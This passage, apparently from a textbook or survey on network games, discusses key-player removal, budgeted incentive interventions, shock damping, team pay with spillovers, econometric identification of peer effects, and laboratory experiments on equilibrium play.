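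Removing the key player, recalculating and removing the new key player may not give the largest fall in the total that removing two players can achieve. At α = 0.2 this method removes players 1 and 2, which lowers the total from 91.7 to 35. Removing player 2 and player 7, who has the same position in the other group, lowers it to 24.4. The fall in the total is the weight of all chains that visit at least one of the removed players, so a chain that visits both counts only once. The chains that visit both players 1 and 2, who are neighbours, have a total weight of 25.3, compared with 13.4 for players 2 and 7.

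Choosing one player at a time still achieves at least three quarters of the largest possible fall from removing two players. The first choice achieves at least half of that fall, because removing one member of the best pair must achieve at least half on its own. By the same reasoning, the second choice achieves at least half of what remains. Here the method achieves 84 per cent of the largest possible fall.

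If all players also compete with one another, the total still rises with the sum of centralities, so the key player stays the same. Removing a player has a smaller effect, however, because the remaining players then face less competition. For the three firms with γ = 0.2, removing firm 2 lowers total output by 1.90, and removing firm 1 lowers it by 1.11.

The formula fails if removing a player causes an inactive player to start acting. In the line at δ = 0.6, players 1 and 3 choose 1 and player 2 chooses 0. If the planner removes player 1, player 2 becomes active, and players 2 and 3 choose 0.625 each. The total falls by 0.75, although player 1 was contributing 1.

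### Changing incentives on a budget

Galeotti and colleagues study a planner who can change every player's standalone incentive before the game begins. Changing player i's incentive from b̂_i to b_i costs (b_i − b̂_i)², and the total cost cannot exceed a budget C. The planner aims to maximize the sum of payoffs, which in the basic game is half the sum of squared actions.

When G is symmetric, the eigenvector patterns described earlier turn this into a separate choice for each pattern. Let b̂_k now be the amount of pattern k in the initial incentives and y_k the amount that the planner adds, with every pattern scaled to length 1. The game multiplies pattern k by 1/(1 − αλ_k), so the planner's problem is

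```
maximise   ½ Σ_k A_k (b̂_k + y_k)²   subject to   Σ_k y_k² ≤ C,
where A_k = 1/(1 − αλ_k)²
```

An extra unit of y_k raises the total payoff by A_k(b̂_k + y_k). It uses up budget in proportion to y_k, so its cost is μy_k, where μ is the value of additional budget. Setting the two equal gives

```
y_k = b̂_k A_k / (μ − A_k)
```

and μ takes the value at which the planner spends exactly C. Patterns with a larger A_k receive a larger change relative to their initial amount.

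The table shows several ways to spend a budget of 1 in the line at α = 0.5.

| Plan | Changes in incentives | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0, 0, 0 | 17 |
| Player 1 only | 1, 0, 0 | 28.75 |
| Player 2 only | 0, 1, 0 | 34 |
| Equal changes | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Optimal changes | 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 | 42.7 |

The planner does better by spreading the budget across players because the cost rises with the square of each change. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change, the planner would spend the whole budget on one player, which in the line would be player 2.

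Maximising total activity is a simpler problem for a planner than maximising total payoff. Each unit of incentive given to player i raises total activity by v_i, the player's influence, so with quadratic costs the best changes in incentives are proportional to influence at every budget. In the line, these changes are in the ratio 3:4:3.

### What a large budget does

When the budget is large, the initial incentives hardly matter, and the planner does best by spending it all on the pattern with the largest A_k. With complements, this pattern is the top eigenvector, whose entries all have the same sign in a connected network. The planner therefore raises everyone's incentive in proportion to their eigenvector centrality, so that the players' responses reinforce one another.

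With substitutes, the largest A_k belongs to the lowest eigenvalue. Its eigenvector gives opposite signs to most pairs of neighbours. In those pairs, the planner raises one player's incentive and lowers the other's, because if both rose, each player's extra effort would discourage the other. In the line at δ = 0.4, with a budget of 0.01, the planner does best by raising the ends' incentives by 0.064 and lowering player 2's by 0.044. This raises the total payoff from 0.82 to 1.02, about twice the gain from changing all the incentives equally.

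Galeotti and colleagues allow negative actions, which matters more in this case than with complements. With a budget of 0.1, their solution already gives player 2 a negative action. If actions cannot be negative, the formula is reliable only for smaller budgets.

How large a budget must be to count as large depends on the gap between the two largest values of A_k, A_1 and A_2. If the planner follows only the leading pattern, the optimal total payoff exceeds the result by less than a fraction e whenever

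```
C > (2/e) × (Σ_i b̂_i²) × (A_2 / (A_1 − A_2))²
```

For the line at α = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 1.06. This bound rises to about 3,250 for a network of two pairs of players, where the players in each pair share a link of weight 1 and a single link of weight 0.1 joins the pairs. The two largest eigenvalues are then 1.05 and 0.95. Raising everyone's incentive is only slightly better than favouring one pair over the other, so any initial difference between the pairs still affects the best plan until the budget is very large. The bound is sufficient but not necessary; a much smaller budget is enough if all four players start with the same incentive.

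With substitutes, the relevant gap is between the two lowest eigenvalues. Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks that look almost alike. The two lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64 in the first network, and −2.62 and −2.30 in the second. In the second, two ways of dividing the players into opposing groups work nearly equally well. With δ = 0.1 and the same initial incentives, the bound is roughly 23 times as high for the second network.

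### Objectives and directed networks

Two games can have the same best responses but opposite best plans. In Galeotti and colleagues' public goods game, players collect information, and the total payoff is minus the sum of squared actions. Its best responses can match those in the line at δ = 0.4, but the planner wants smaller actions. With a budget of 0.01, the best plan lowers each end player's incentive by about 0.069 and raises player 2's by 0.023, nearly the reverse of the plan above. In practice, the planner would lower a player's incentive to collect information by giving them some directly.

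For directed networks, the eigenvectors of G no longer split the planner's problem into independent parts, so Galeotti and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of I − αG, which finds patterns of incentives that produce unrelated patterns of actions. In the earlier hierarchy at α = 0.8, where B responds to A, and C and D respond to B, a planner who cares about payoffs and has a large budget would raise incentives nearly equally for A and B, and about 38 per cent as much for each of C and D. A planner who wants activity to fall and can only remove one person should choose B.

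### Damping shocks

A planner may prefer to make the outcome steadier. Damonte and colleagues study a planner who can divide player i's shock by a number z_i, which is at least 1. Insurance or a backup supplier could have this effect. The planner minimises Q-volatility, the measure defined earlier that includes the variance of the total as a special case:

```
minimise   Σ_i π_i² σ_i² / z_i²   subject to   Σ_i c_i z_i² ≤ β
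```

Here c_i is player i's cost coefficient and β is the budget. Leaving every shock unchanged uses Σ_i c_i of the budget, so volatility falls only if β exceeds that sum.

For any player whose shock the planner damps, the marginal benefit, 2π_i²σ_i²/z_i³, must be proportional to the marginal cost, 2c_i z_i. This gives the rule

```
z_i = max(1, ω_i/t),   where ω_i = √(π_i σ_i / √c_i)
```

The number t falls as the budget rises. The planner starts with the player who has the highest ω_i and adds the others as t falls below their ω_i. Engineers call this kind of solution water-filling, because water poured onto an uneven floor also covers the lowest part first.

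For the variance of the total, π_i is the player's influence. In the line at α = 0.5, with unit costs and variances, a budget of 3 buys no damping and the variance is 34. Between 3 and 10/3, the planner damps only player 2's shock, and the variance is 18 + 16/(β − 2). Above 10/3, the planner damps all three, with z_i² = βv_i/10, and the variance is

```
Σ_i v_i² × 10/(β v_i) = 100/β
```

A budget of 5 therefore reduces the variance to 20, and a budget of 10 to 10. Player 2 still contributes the most, because the planner damps shocks in proportion to the square root of influence, while a shock's effect on the total is proportional to influence itself.

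Which players a planner should target first depends on the objective. In the earlier star, where the hub follows the average of the others, suppose there are six players around the hub and α = 0.5. With a budget of 7, the planner cannot damp any shocks. A planner who wants a stable average damps only the hub's shock until the budget reaches about 9.7. A planner who wants to keep the players close together first damps the shocks of the other six, and damps the hub's as well only when the budget reaches about 9.9.

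### Preparing for the worst shocks

The rule requires the planner to know the variance of each player's shock. Damonte and colleagues also consider a planner who knows only a limit on the variances, Σ_i η_i²σ_i² ≤ 1, where a higher η_i makes large shocks to player i less plausible. The planner chooses the damping, and an adversary then chooses the variances that do the most harm.

Volatility is linear in the variances, so the adversary puts everything on the player with the highest π_i/(η_i z_i). The planner's best reply is to reduce this maximum as far as the budget allows:

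```
z_i = max(1, (π_i/η_i)/t)
```

Damping is now proportional to π_i rather than to its square root, so the planner concentrates more on the players whose shocks do the most damage. The costs c_i affect how much damping the budget can buy, but not the order in which the planner includes players.

The table compares the two rules on the line network with a budget of 5 and every η_i equal to 1. The third column is the variance of the total when every shock has variance 1. The last column is the highest variance the adversary can cause with a total shock variance of 1.

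| Rule | z_i² | Variance with equal shocks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known variances | 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 20 | 8 |
| Worst case | 1.32, 2.35, 1.32 | 20.4 | 6.8 |

Here, preparing for the worst case lowers the worst-case variance by 15 per cent and raises the variance with equal shocks by only 2 per cent. Both rules assume that the shocks are uncorrelated.

### Paying members of a team

Employers can rarely set a worker's incentive directly, because they see the team's results more easily than each person's effort. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) studies an employer who can base pay only on a team's outcome, such as whether a project succeeds. The workers' efforts determine the team's performance, which determines the probability of each outcome.

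Pay then changes the strength of the links themselves. A colleague's effort may make a worker's own effort more productive, but the worker benefits only if success brings them a payment. In the model with two outcomes and quadratic effort costs, the weight with which worker i responds to worker j is

```
(effect of performance on the chance of success)
    × (i's utility from the success payment) × g_ij
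```

where g_ij measures how much the two workers' efforts complement each other in production. The employer therefore cannot calculate the Leontief matrix once and then choose the payments, because each set of payments produces a different matrix.

Dasaratha and colleagues show that an optimal contract must equalize productivity × centrality × responsiveness across all workers who are paid in a given outcome. Productivity is the direct effect of a worker's effort on performance. Centrality is the full effect on performance of slightly strengthening the worker's incentive, including colleagues' responses. Responsiveness is high for workers who value extra money and whose marginal cost of effort rises slowly. If the product were higher for one worker than for another, the employer could get the same performance for less money by shifting some pay from the second worker to the first.

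In one example, two workers are good on their own and two mainly make others more productive. When complementarities are very weak, the best contract pays the first two about sixteen times as much as the others. As complementarities grow, the gap closes, and then the contract pays the second two more. An employer who ignores the spillovers can lose most of the available profit, especially when the chance of success rises steeply with performance.

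A stronger link can even reduce a worker's share of the pay. Suppose the workers are equally productive on their own and care only about expected pay and effort costs. The total pay of a worker's colleagues, weighted by the links, must then be the same for every paid worker. With links of 1 between workers 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 0.2 between 2 and 3, workers 1 and 2 receive half each and worker 3 receives nothing. If the link between 2 and 3 rises to 0.4, the shares become about 45, 39 and 16 per cent. Worker 2's share falls because worker 3 is now worth paying, and workers 2 and 3 are both colleagues of worker 1.

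Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila (2024), in *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace*, keep the links fixed and add risk. Workers' effort costs depend on their colleagues' efforts, and the firm pays each worker a salary plus a share of total output, which is uncertain. Workers dislike risk, so the firm has to compensate them for uncertain pay. When workers' efforts are substitutes in production, the most central worker gets the strongest incentive only if output is risky enough. Otherwise, the firm favours workers who are closer to those they influence.

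### Working from a poor map of the network

All these calculations use the network, which planners often know only roughly. Partial information can be worse than none. Suppose a planner with a budget of 1 in the line at α = 0.5 does not know about the link between players 2 and 3. This planner sees a pair and an isolated player and raises their incentives by 0.70, 0.70 and 0.11. The total payoff is 39.9, less than the 42.3 from raising everyone's incentives equally. The planner would also think that removing player 1 lowers activity as much as removing player 2.

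In very large networks, the list of links can be replaced by a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of interaction between players with labels x and y. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025) study players who choose actions over time and a planner with a fixed budget who changes the players' objectives to raise average welfare. They prove that the limiting game with infinitely many players has a unique optimal intervention, and that this intervention is nearly optimal in large finite networks. The result covers networks sampled at random from the graphon, and they bound how quickly the error shrinks as the network grows.

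For example, suppose a large population has two groups of equal size. Two people are linked with probability 0.6 if they are in the same group and 0.2 otherwise, and each person responds to the sum of their neighbours' actions divided by the population size, with α = 1.5. The multiplier is 2.5 for an equal change in everyone's incentive and about 1.43 for a change that raises one group's incentives and lowers the other's by the same amount. Changes that average to zero within each group have a multiplier close to 1. A planner with a large budget should therefore raise everyone's incentive by about the same amount, and does not need to observe any individual link.

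This works in dense networks, where the number of neighbours grows with the population, because each person has so many links that random differences between them average out. Most people have only a few close friends, however large their town is, so the details of individual links can still matter in a friendship network.

Dasaratha and colleagues consider an employer who measures spillovers with error and adjusts pay whenever the balance condition appears to fail. Small errors do little harm if spillovers are moderate. But if spillovers are strong and the team is almost divided into separate groups, even a tiny error can mislead the employer about which group responds more. This cannot happen if the gap between the leading eigenvalues is large enough.

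In one example, a planner confuses two pairs of players that are not connected to each other. One pair has a link of weight 1 and the other a link of weight 1.01. At α = 0.5, the multipliers for raising both incentives in a pair are 2 and 2.02, so choosing the wrong pair hardly matters. At α = 0.95, they are 20 and 24.7, so the same 1 per cent error in link weight reduces the effect by almost a fifth.

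Treating everyone alike is sometimes enough. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues calculate what a firm loses if it must offer the same contract to all workers in a job category. When output is very risky, the loss is approximately proportional to the variance of centrality within the category, so it is zero if all the workers are equally central. Similarly, in the line at α = 0.5, equal changes achieve about 98 per cent of the largest possible gain in total payoff because the centralities of 3, 4 and 3 are close together.

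## Estimating best responses from data and experiments

So far, the links and α have been known. To estimate α from data, a researcher can treat the best response as a regression:

```
x_i = γ z_i + δ Σ_j g_ij z_j + α Σ_j g_ij x_j + ε_i
```

Here z_i is an observed characteristic, such as the education of pupil i's parents, and ε_i covers everything unobserved. The friends' characteristics also appear, because a friend's educated parents might help pupil i directly. Root and Sadler point out that linear-quadratic payoffs are the most natural foundation for such regressions.

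Ordinary regression gives the wrong α because friends influence each other at the same time. Suppose we observe many pairs of friends with α = 0.5 and independent shocks of equal variance. Regressing one friend's hours on the other's gives a slope of 2α/(1 + α²), or 0.8. The slope is too high because a shock to either friend raises both friends' hours, so the correlation between their hours reflects influence in both directions.

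The slope would also be 0.8 if friends had no influence on each other but each pair shared a teacher whose effect had four times the variance of the individual shocks. Or friends may have chosen each other because both like studying. *Networks* (2016) notes that friends often have similar characteristics and would make similar decisions anyway. The explanation matters for policy because a tutor who raises one friend's incentive by an hour raises the pair's total by two hours when α is 0.5, but by only one when friends have no influence.

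### The reflection problem

Assigning friends at random would deal with the last explanation, but not with mutual influence. Charles Manski described the difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. It is most severe when everyone responds to the average of the same group. Let x̄ and z̄ be the group averages. Leaving out the shocks, averaging the best responses gives x̄ = (γ + δ)z̄/(1 − α), and substituting this back gives

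```
x_i = γ z_i + [(αγ + δ)/(1 − α)] z̄
```

We can estimate only γ and the number in square brackets from the data. If both are 1, pupils could be responding to one another's work (α = 0.5, δ = 0) or only to the education of one another's parents (α = 0, δ = 1).

A curved response can allow a researcher to separate the two effects, but *Networks* warns that the answer then depends on exactly how the response departs from a straight line. *Who Matters to Whom?* argues that if the shape of the response is unknown, the researcher needs a variable that changes the friends' behaviour but does not enter the person's own equation.

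### Friends of friends

In 2009 Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed that the network can supply this. In the line, player 3 is not a friend of player 1, so player 3's characteristic z_3 can affect player 1 only through player 2. At α = 0.5 with γ = 1 and δ = 0, a unit rise in z_3 raises player 2's action by 1 and player 1's by 0.5. Dividing player 1's increase by player 2's gives α. Here z_3 is an instrument, a source of variation in player 2's action that is unrelated to player 1's own shock.

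Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, restate the conditions for this to work. The sum αγ + δ must not be zero, or a friend's characteristic would have no net effect. The matrices I, G and G² must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The line meets this condition because G² has a nonzero entry for players 1 and 3, where I and G both have zero. In a triangle, everybody's friends of friends are already their friends, and G² = 2I + G, so the condition fails.

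Researchers often also allow each school or network its own unobserved effect, which removes whatever its members share. Friends of friends are then no longer enough, and *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) points to friends three steps away instead. The main condition is that I, G, G² and G³ are linearly independent. A line of four players meets this condition, but the three-player line does not because G³ = 2G. *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students* (2024) notes that this result assumes everyone has a friend, and extends it to schools where some pupils have none.

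### When the instruments fail

Even when the conditions hold, the instrument may be too weak to be useful. The estimate of α is a ratio, so if z_3 moves player 2's action by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in player 1's measured response shifts the estimate by 0.5.

Canen and Chadha show that this can happen in both very sparse and very dense networks. In a sparse network, few people have any friends of friends. For example, in a network linking US legislators who attended the same institutions, the median member has no direct or second-order links. In a dense random network, nearly everyone is a friend of a friend, so G² adds little to G. The method works best between these extremes. Canen and Chadha also re-examined a 2017 study of alliances and rivalries in the Second Congo War, using a test that remains valid with weak instruments. The confidence intervals became much wider and included zero.

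A missing link can distort an estimate more than a weak instrument can. Suppose three pupils form a triangle, but the survey misses the friendship between 1 and 3. The researcher sees a line and uses z_3 as an instrument for pupil 2's action when estimating pupil 1's best response. Because z_3 actually moves the actions of pupils 1 and 2 equally, the estimate is 1 whatever the true α is.

The instruments also assume that friendships are unrelated to the unobserved shocks. If studious pupils choose studious friends, and those friends do the same, z_3 may be correlated with player 1's own taste for studying. Newer methods relax this assumption. The 2024 study of isolated students lets links depend on unobserved factors. *Effects of Disruptive Peers in Endogenous Social Networks* (Santavirta and Sarzosa, 2025) uses survey data on friendships to study disruptive classmates when pupils choose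 their own friends.

### Estimates from schools

*Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education* (Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, 2009) tests whether centrality predicts school marks. It uses Add Health, a survey of US pupils in grades 7–12 in 1994–95 that asked each pupil to name up to five male and five female best friends. The main estimates cover 11,491 pupils in 181 separate networks.

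One model treats a pupil's marks as the sum of two parts. The first depends on the characteristics of the pupil and their friends. The second is the outcome of a quadratic network game in which a pupil's standalone incentive is proportional to their number of friends. When the model was fitted by maximum likelihood, with a separate effect for each network, a rise of one standard deviation in Katz–Bonacich centrality went with a rise of about 7 per cent of a standard deviation in marks, compared with about 17 per cent for parental education.

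The estimated interaction strength was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.14. This cannot be α for links of weight 1, so the estimate must refer to links on another scale. The pupils named 5.48 friends on average, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric network is at least its average number of links, so αρ(G) would be above 3 with links of weight 1. The team's summary also reports a standard deviation of 2.79 for the centrality scores, which is impossible for scores between 0.32 and 3.48. The sign of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

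The estimate may also partly reflect what friends have in common rather than their influence on each other, because it comes largely from the correlation between friends' unexplained marks. The network fixed effects remove what a whole network shares, but not what a small circle of friends within it shares, such as a teacher or a liking for school. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues found no significant correlation between pupils' characteristics and the averages of their networks. This eases the concern that similar pupils sort into the same networks, but does less to address the concern that they choose similar friends within them.

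Shangguan (2020), in *Peer effects identified through social networks. Evidence from Uruguayan schools*, used network instruments and a separate effect for each classroom. When peers' scores in reading or mathematics rose by one standard deviation, a pupil's own score rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. The 7 per cent above measures the effect of a pupil's position rather than of friends' scores, so the two figures are not comparable.

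### How much an error in α matters

A modest error in α can produce a large error in the predicted effect of a policy because feedback compounds. The table shows the line when every b_i is 1.

| α | Influence of player 1 or 3 | Influence of player 2 | Total action | Variance of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.06 | 2.65 | 6.76 | 15.5σ² |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 34σ² |
| 0.6 | 5.71 | 7.86 | 19.29 | 127σ² |

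An estimate of α = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.6. As α rises across that range, the total almost triples and its variance rises eightfold. Because the total rises faster at higher α, putting the average α into the formula understates the expected total, which is 13 if α is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6.

In the line, player 2 has the most influence at all three values, so a planner could still choose the right target. But in a criminal network shaped like the earlier example of 11 players, the key player is player 2 when α is below about 0.19 and player 1 when it is above. Police who estimated α at 0.18, with a standard error of 0.02, could not tell which of the two to arrest.

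### Do people follow the average?

Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, tested the assumption that pupils respond to their friends' average. They replaced the average with

```
(average of x_j^β over i's friends)^(1/β)
```

At β = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. A higher β puts more weight on the most active friends, and a lower β puts more on the least active. For three friends with marks of 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 3 at β = 1, about 3.29 at β = 3.9 and almost exactly 4 at β = 372. The payoff allows for both spillovers and conformity, and data on pupils with no friends help separate the two.

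The data again came from Add Health, this time covering more than 70,000 pupils in 134 schools and ten activities, five of which are in the table. The total peer effect is the slope of the best response with respect to the norm.

| Activity | Estimated β | Total peer effect | Total if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 372 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Study effort | 3.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Risky behaviour | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
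| Drinking | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Trouble at school | −386 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Boucher and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that people respond to their friends' average behaviour for every activity except risky behaviour. A student's marks respond to those of the highest-scoring friend and hardly at all to those of other friends. Spillovers account for most of the peer effect on marks, while conformity dominates for study effort, drinking and smoking.

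Some of these results are fragile. Leaving out pupils without friends moved the estimate for drinking from 0.4, which gives more weight to less active friends, to 4.32, which gives more weight to more active ones. The paper reports that this check rejects the average for all activities, but its table shows a significant difference for only three of the seven with a finite estimate. For fighting, the table indicates that the most active friends matter, while the text says the least active do. The evidence against the average is strongest for marks and self-esteem, where both versions of the estimate indicate that the top friends matter.

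To see how much harm a wrong assumption about friends' influence would do, they calculated the taxes and subsidies that would lead pupils to the choices a planner would make. For marks, a planner who assumes that pupils follow their friends' average subsidises everyone. But if only the friend with the highest mark matters, raising the mark of the weakest of three friends from 2 to 2.3 helps nobody else, although it raises the three friends' average by 0.1. The planner should then give nothing to many pupils and a lot to the top pupil in each circle of friends, especially in circles where all the marks are low.

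For risky behaviour, a planner who assumes that pupils respond to their friends' average would subsidise some cautious pupils to take more risks, because conformity makes pupils worse off when they differ from their friends. A planner who uses the estimated β of 0.8 would mostly tax risky behaviour instead. Boucher and colleagues advise against taking the exact figures at face value, because their analysis treats friendships as given.

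### Inferring the network from actions

Sometimes researchers observe actions but not links. In 2020 Leng, Dong, Wu and Pentland proposed methods that estimate the links and the standalone incentives in linear-quadratic games together from the players' actions.

The covariances of actions show why this is possible. Suppose the same players face many rounds of independent shocks with variance 1 and observe all of them. The covariance matrix of their actions is LL′, and for a symmetric network its inverse is (I − αG)². In the line at α = 0.5, this is

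```
 1.25   −1    0.25
 −1     1.5   −1
 0.25   −1    1.25
```

The entry for players 1 and 3 in this inverse is 0.25 only because both respond to player 2, so reading zeros as missing links and nonzero entries as links, as statisticians often do, would add a false link between them. The matrix square root of the inverse is I − αG, which has −0.5 for each of the two real links and zero for players 1 and 3. From this matrix we can recover each product αg_ij, but not α and the weights separately.

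Directed networks are harder to estimate because the covariance matrix of ten players contains only 55 different numbers, while a directed network of ten players has 90 possible weights. The researcher therefore needs further assumptions or data on incentives. When people choose among a few distinct options, their choices over time can reveal whether a neighbour changes their preferences or only the options they consider.

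### Equilibrium play in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people play the equilibrium. The researcher sets the payoffs and links, so α does not have to be estimated. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, used the linear-quadratic game with complements. They recruited 234 people online to play 40 rounds in one of four networks, with positions randomly reassigned each round. Efforts could be any whole number from 0 to 100. The standalone incentive was 20, and α was 0.1 in the smaller networks and 1/6 in the largest. The table gives average efforts in the last ten rounds.

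| Network | Position | Equilibrium | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 9 | Any | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel of 9 | Hub | 44 | 51.0 |
| Wheel of 9 | Rim | 31 | 34.9 |
| 15 players | In a cluster | 38 | 39.2 |
| 21 players | In a cluster | 77–78 | 79.0–79.4 |
| 21 players | Next to the centre | 38 | 40.8 |
| 21 players | Centre | 33 | 39.0 |
| 21 players | Edge | 33 | 34.6 |

In the circle, players settled about halfway between the equilibrium and the planner's choice of 33, which would have paid everyone more. The published version, Gallo and Yan (2023), also reports that this cooperation weakens in the wheel. In the two larger networks, no average differed significantly from the equilibrium.

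Players may have reached these averages by counting their links. In the largest network, the central player and the players next to the centre have two links each, but the central player should exert less effort because its neighbours are less active. People in the centre nevertheless chose nearly the same effort as those next to it.

Efforts also varied widely around their averages. In the clusters of the 15-player network, the standard deviation was 12.6. A spread of that size around the best response lowers a player's payoff by about 80 points, or 11 per cent of the equilibrium payoff.

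*Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested both complements and substitutes, again with linear-quadratic payoffs. Groups of 25 people played 40 rounds with b_i = 10 and α = 0.1 or −0.1. In one network, each of five core players was linked to the other four and to four outer players, who had no other links. The other network was random.

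Choices rose with centrality in all four cases, but less than they would in equilibrium. For each additional unit of equilibrium effort, actual effort rose by 0.88 units in the core network with substitutes and by 0.65 to 0.68 in the other three cases. With complements, core players chose about 21.3 on average and outer players about 12.9, compared with equilibrium choices of 25 and 12.5. A researcher who mistook these averages for an equilibrium would infer an α of about 0.14 from the outer players and 0.08 from the core. *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks*, a later paper by the same team, also finds that choices rise with centrality less than the theory predicts.

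Choi and colleagues rule out several explanations. Simulated players who best respond to the previous round soon reach the equilibrium, even if they make random errors. A wish to raise the group's earnings does not fit the results either, since earnings were below the equilibrium level in three of the four cases.

Their preferred explanation is that people copy successful players in similar positions. A core player who does slightly less than the equilibrium effort loses almost nothing but noticeably lowers the other core players' payoffs. The player then looks successful by comparison, so others copy the lower effort. In the core network with complements, this process settles at 21.2 and 12.1, close to the observed choices. Choi and colleagues showed players everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, whereas Gallo and Yan showed them only their own points and their neighbours' efforts.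 This may be why copying mattered more in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) gave players only two options, active or inactive, so their games are not linear-quadratic. With complements, an inactive player earned 50 and an active one earned 33.33 for each active neighbour. With substitutes, a player earned 100 if they or a neighbour were active, and being active cost 50. In the first experiment, 240 students in Innsbruck played in networks of five.

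When a game had only one equilibrium, play was close to it. When there were several and the players knew the network, the outcome depended on the type of game. With complements, players chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. With substitutes, three players were usually active although two would have been enough, which slightly lowered the group's total payoff but made a mistake less harmful. Players with complements found it much harder to coordinate on the best equilibrium when they did not know which of three networks they were in.

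In *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and Du also ran experiments on games with complements and substitutes, but found that people did not play the equilibrium the theory predicts. In both types of game, people with more neighbours made the socially beneficial choice less often.
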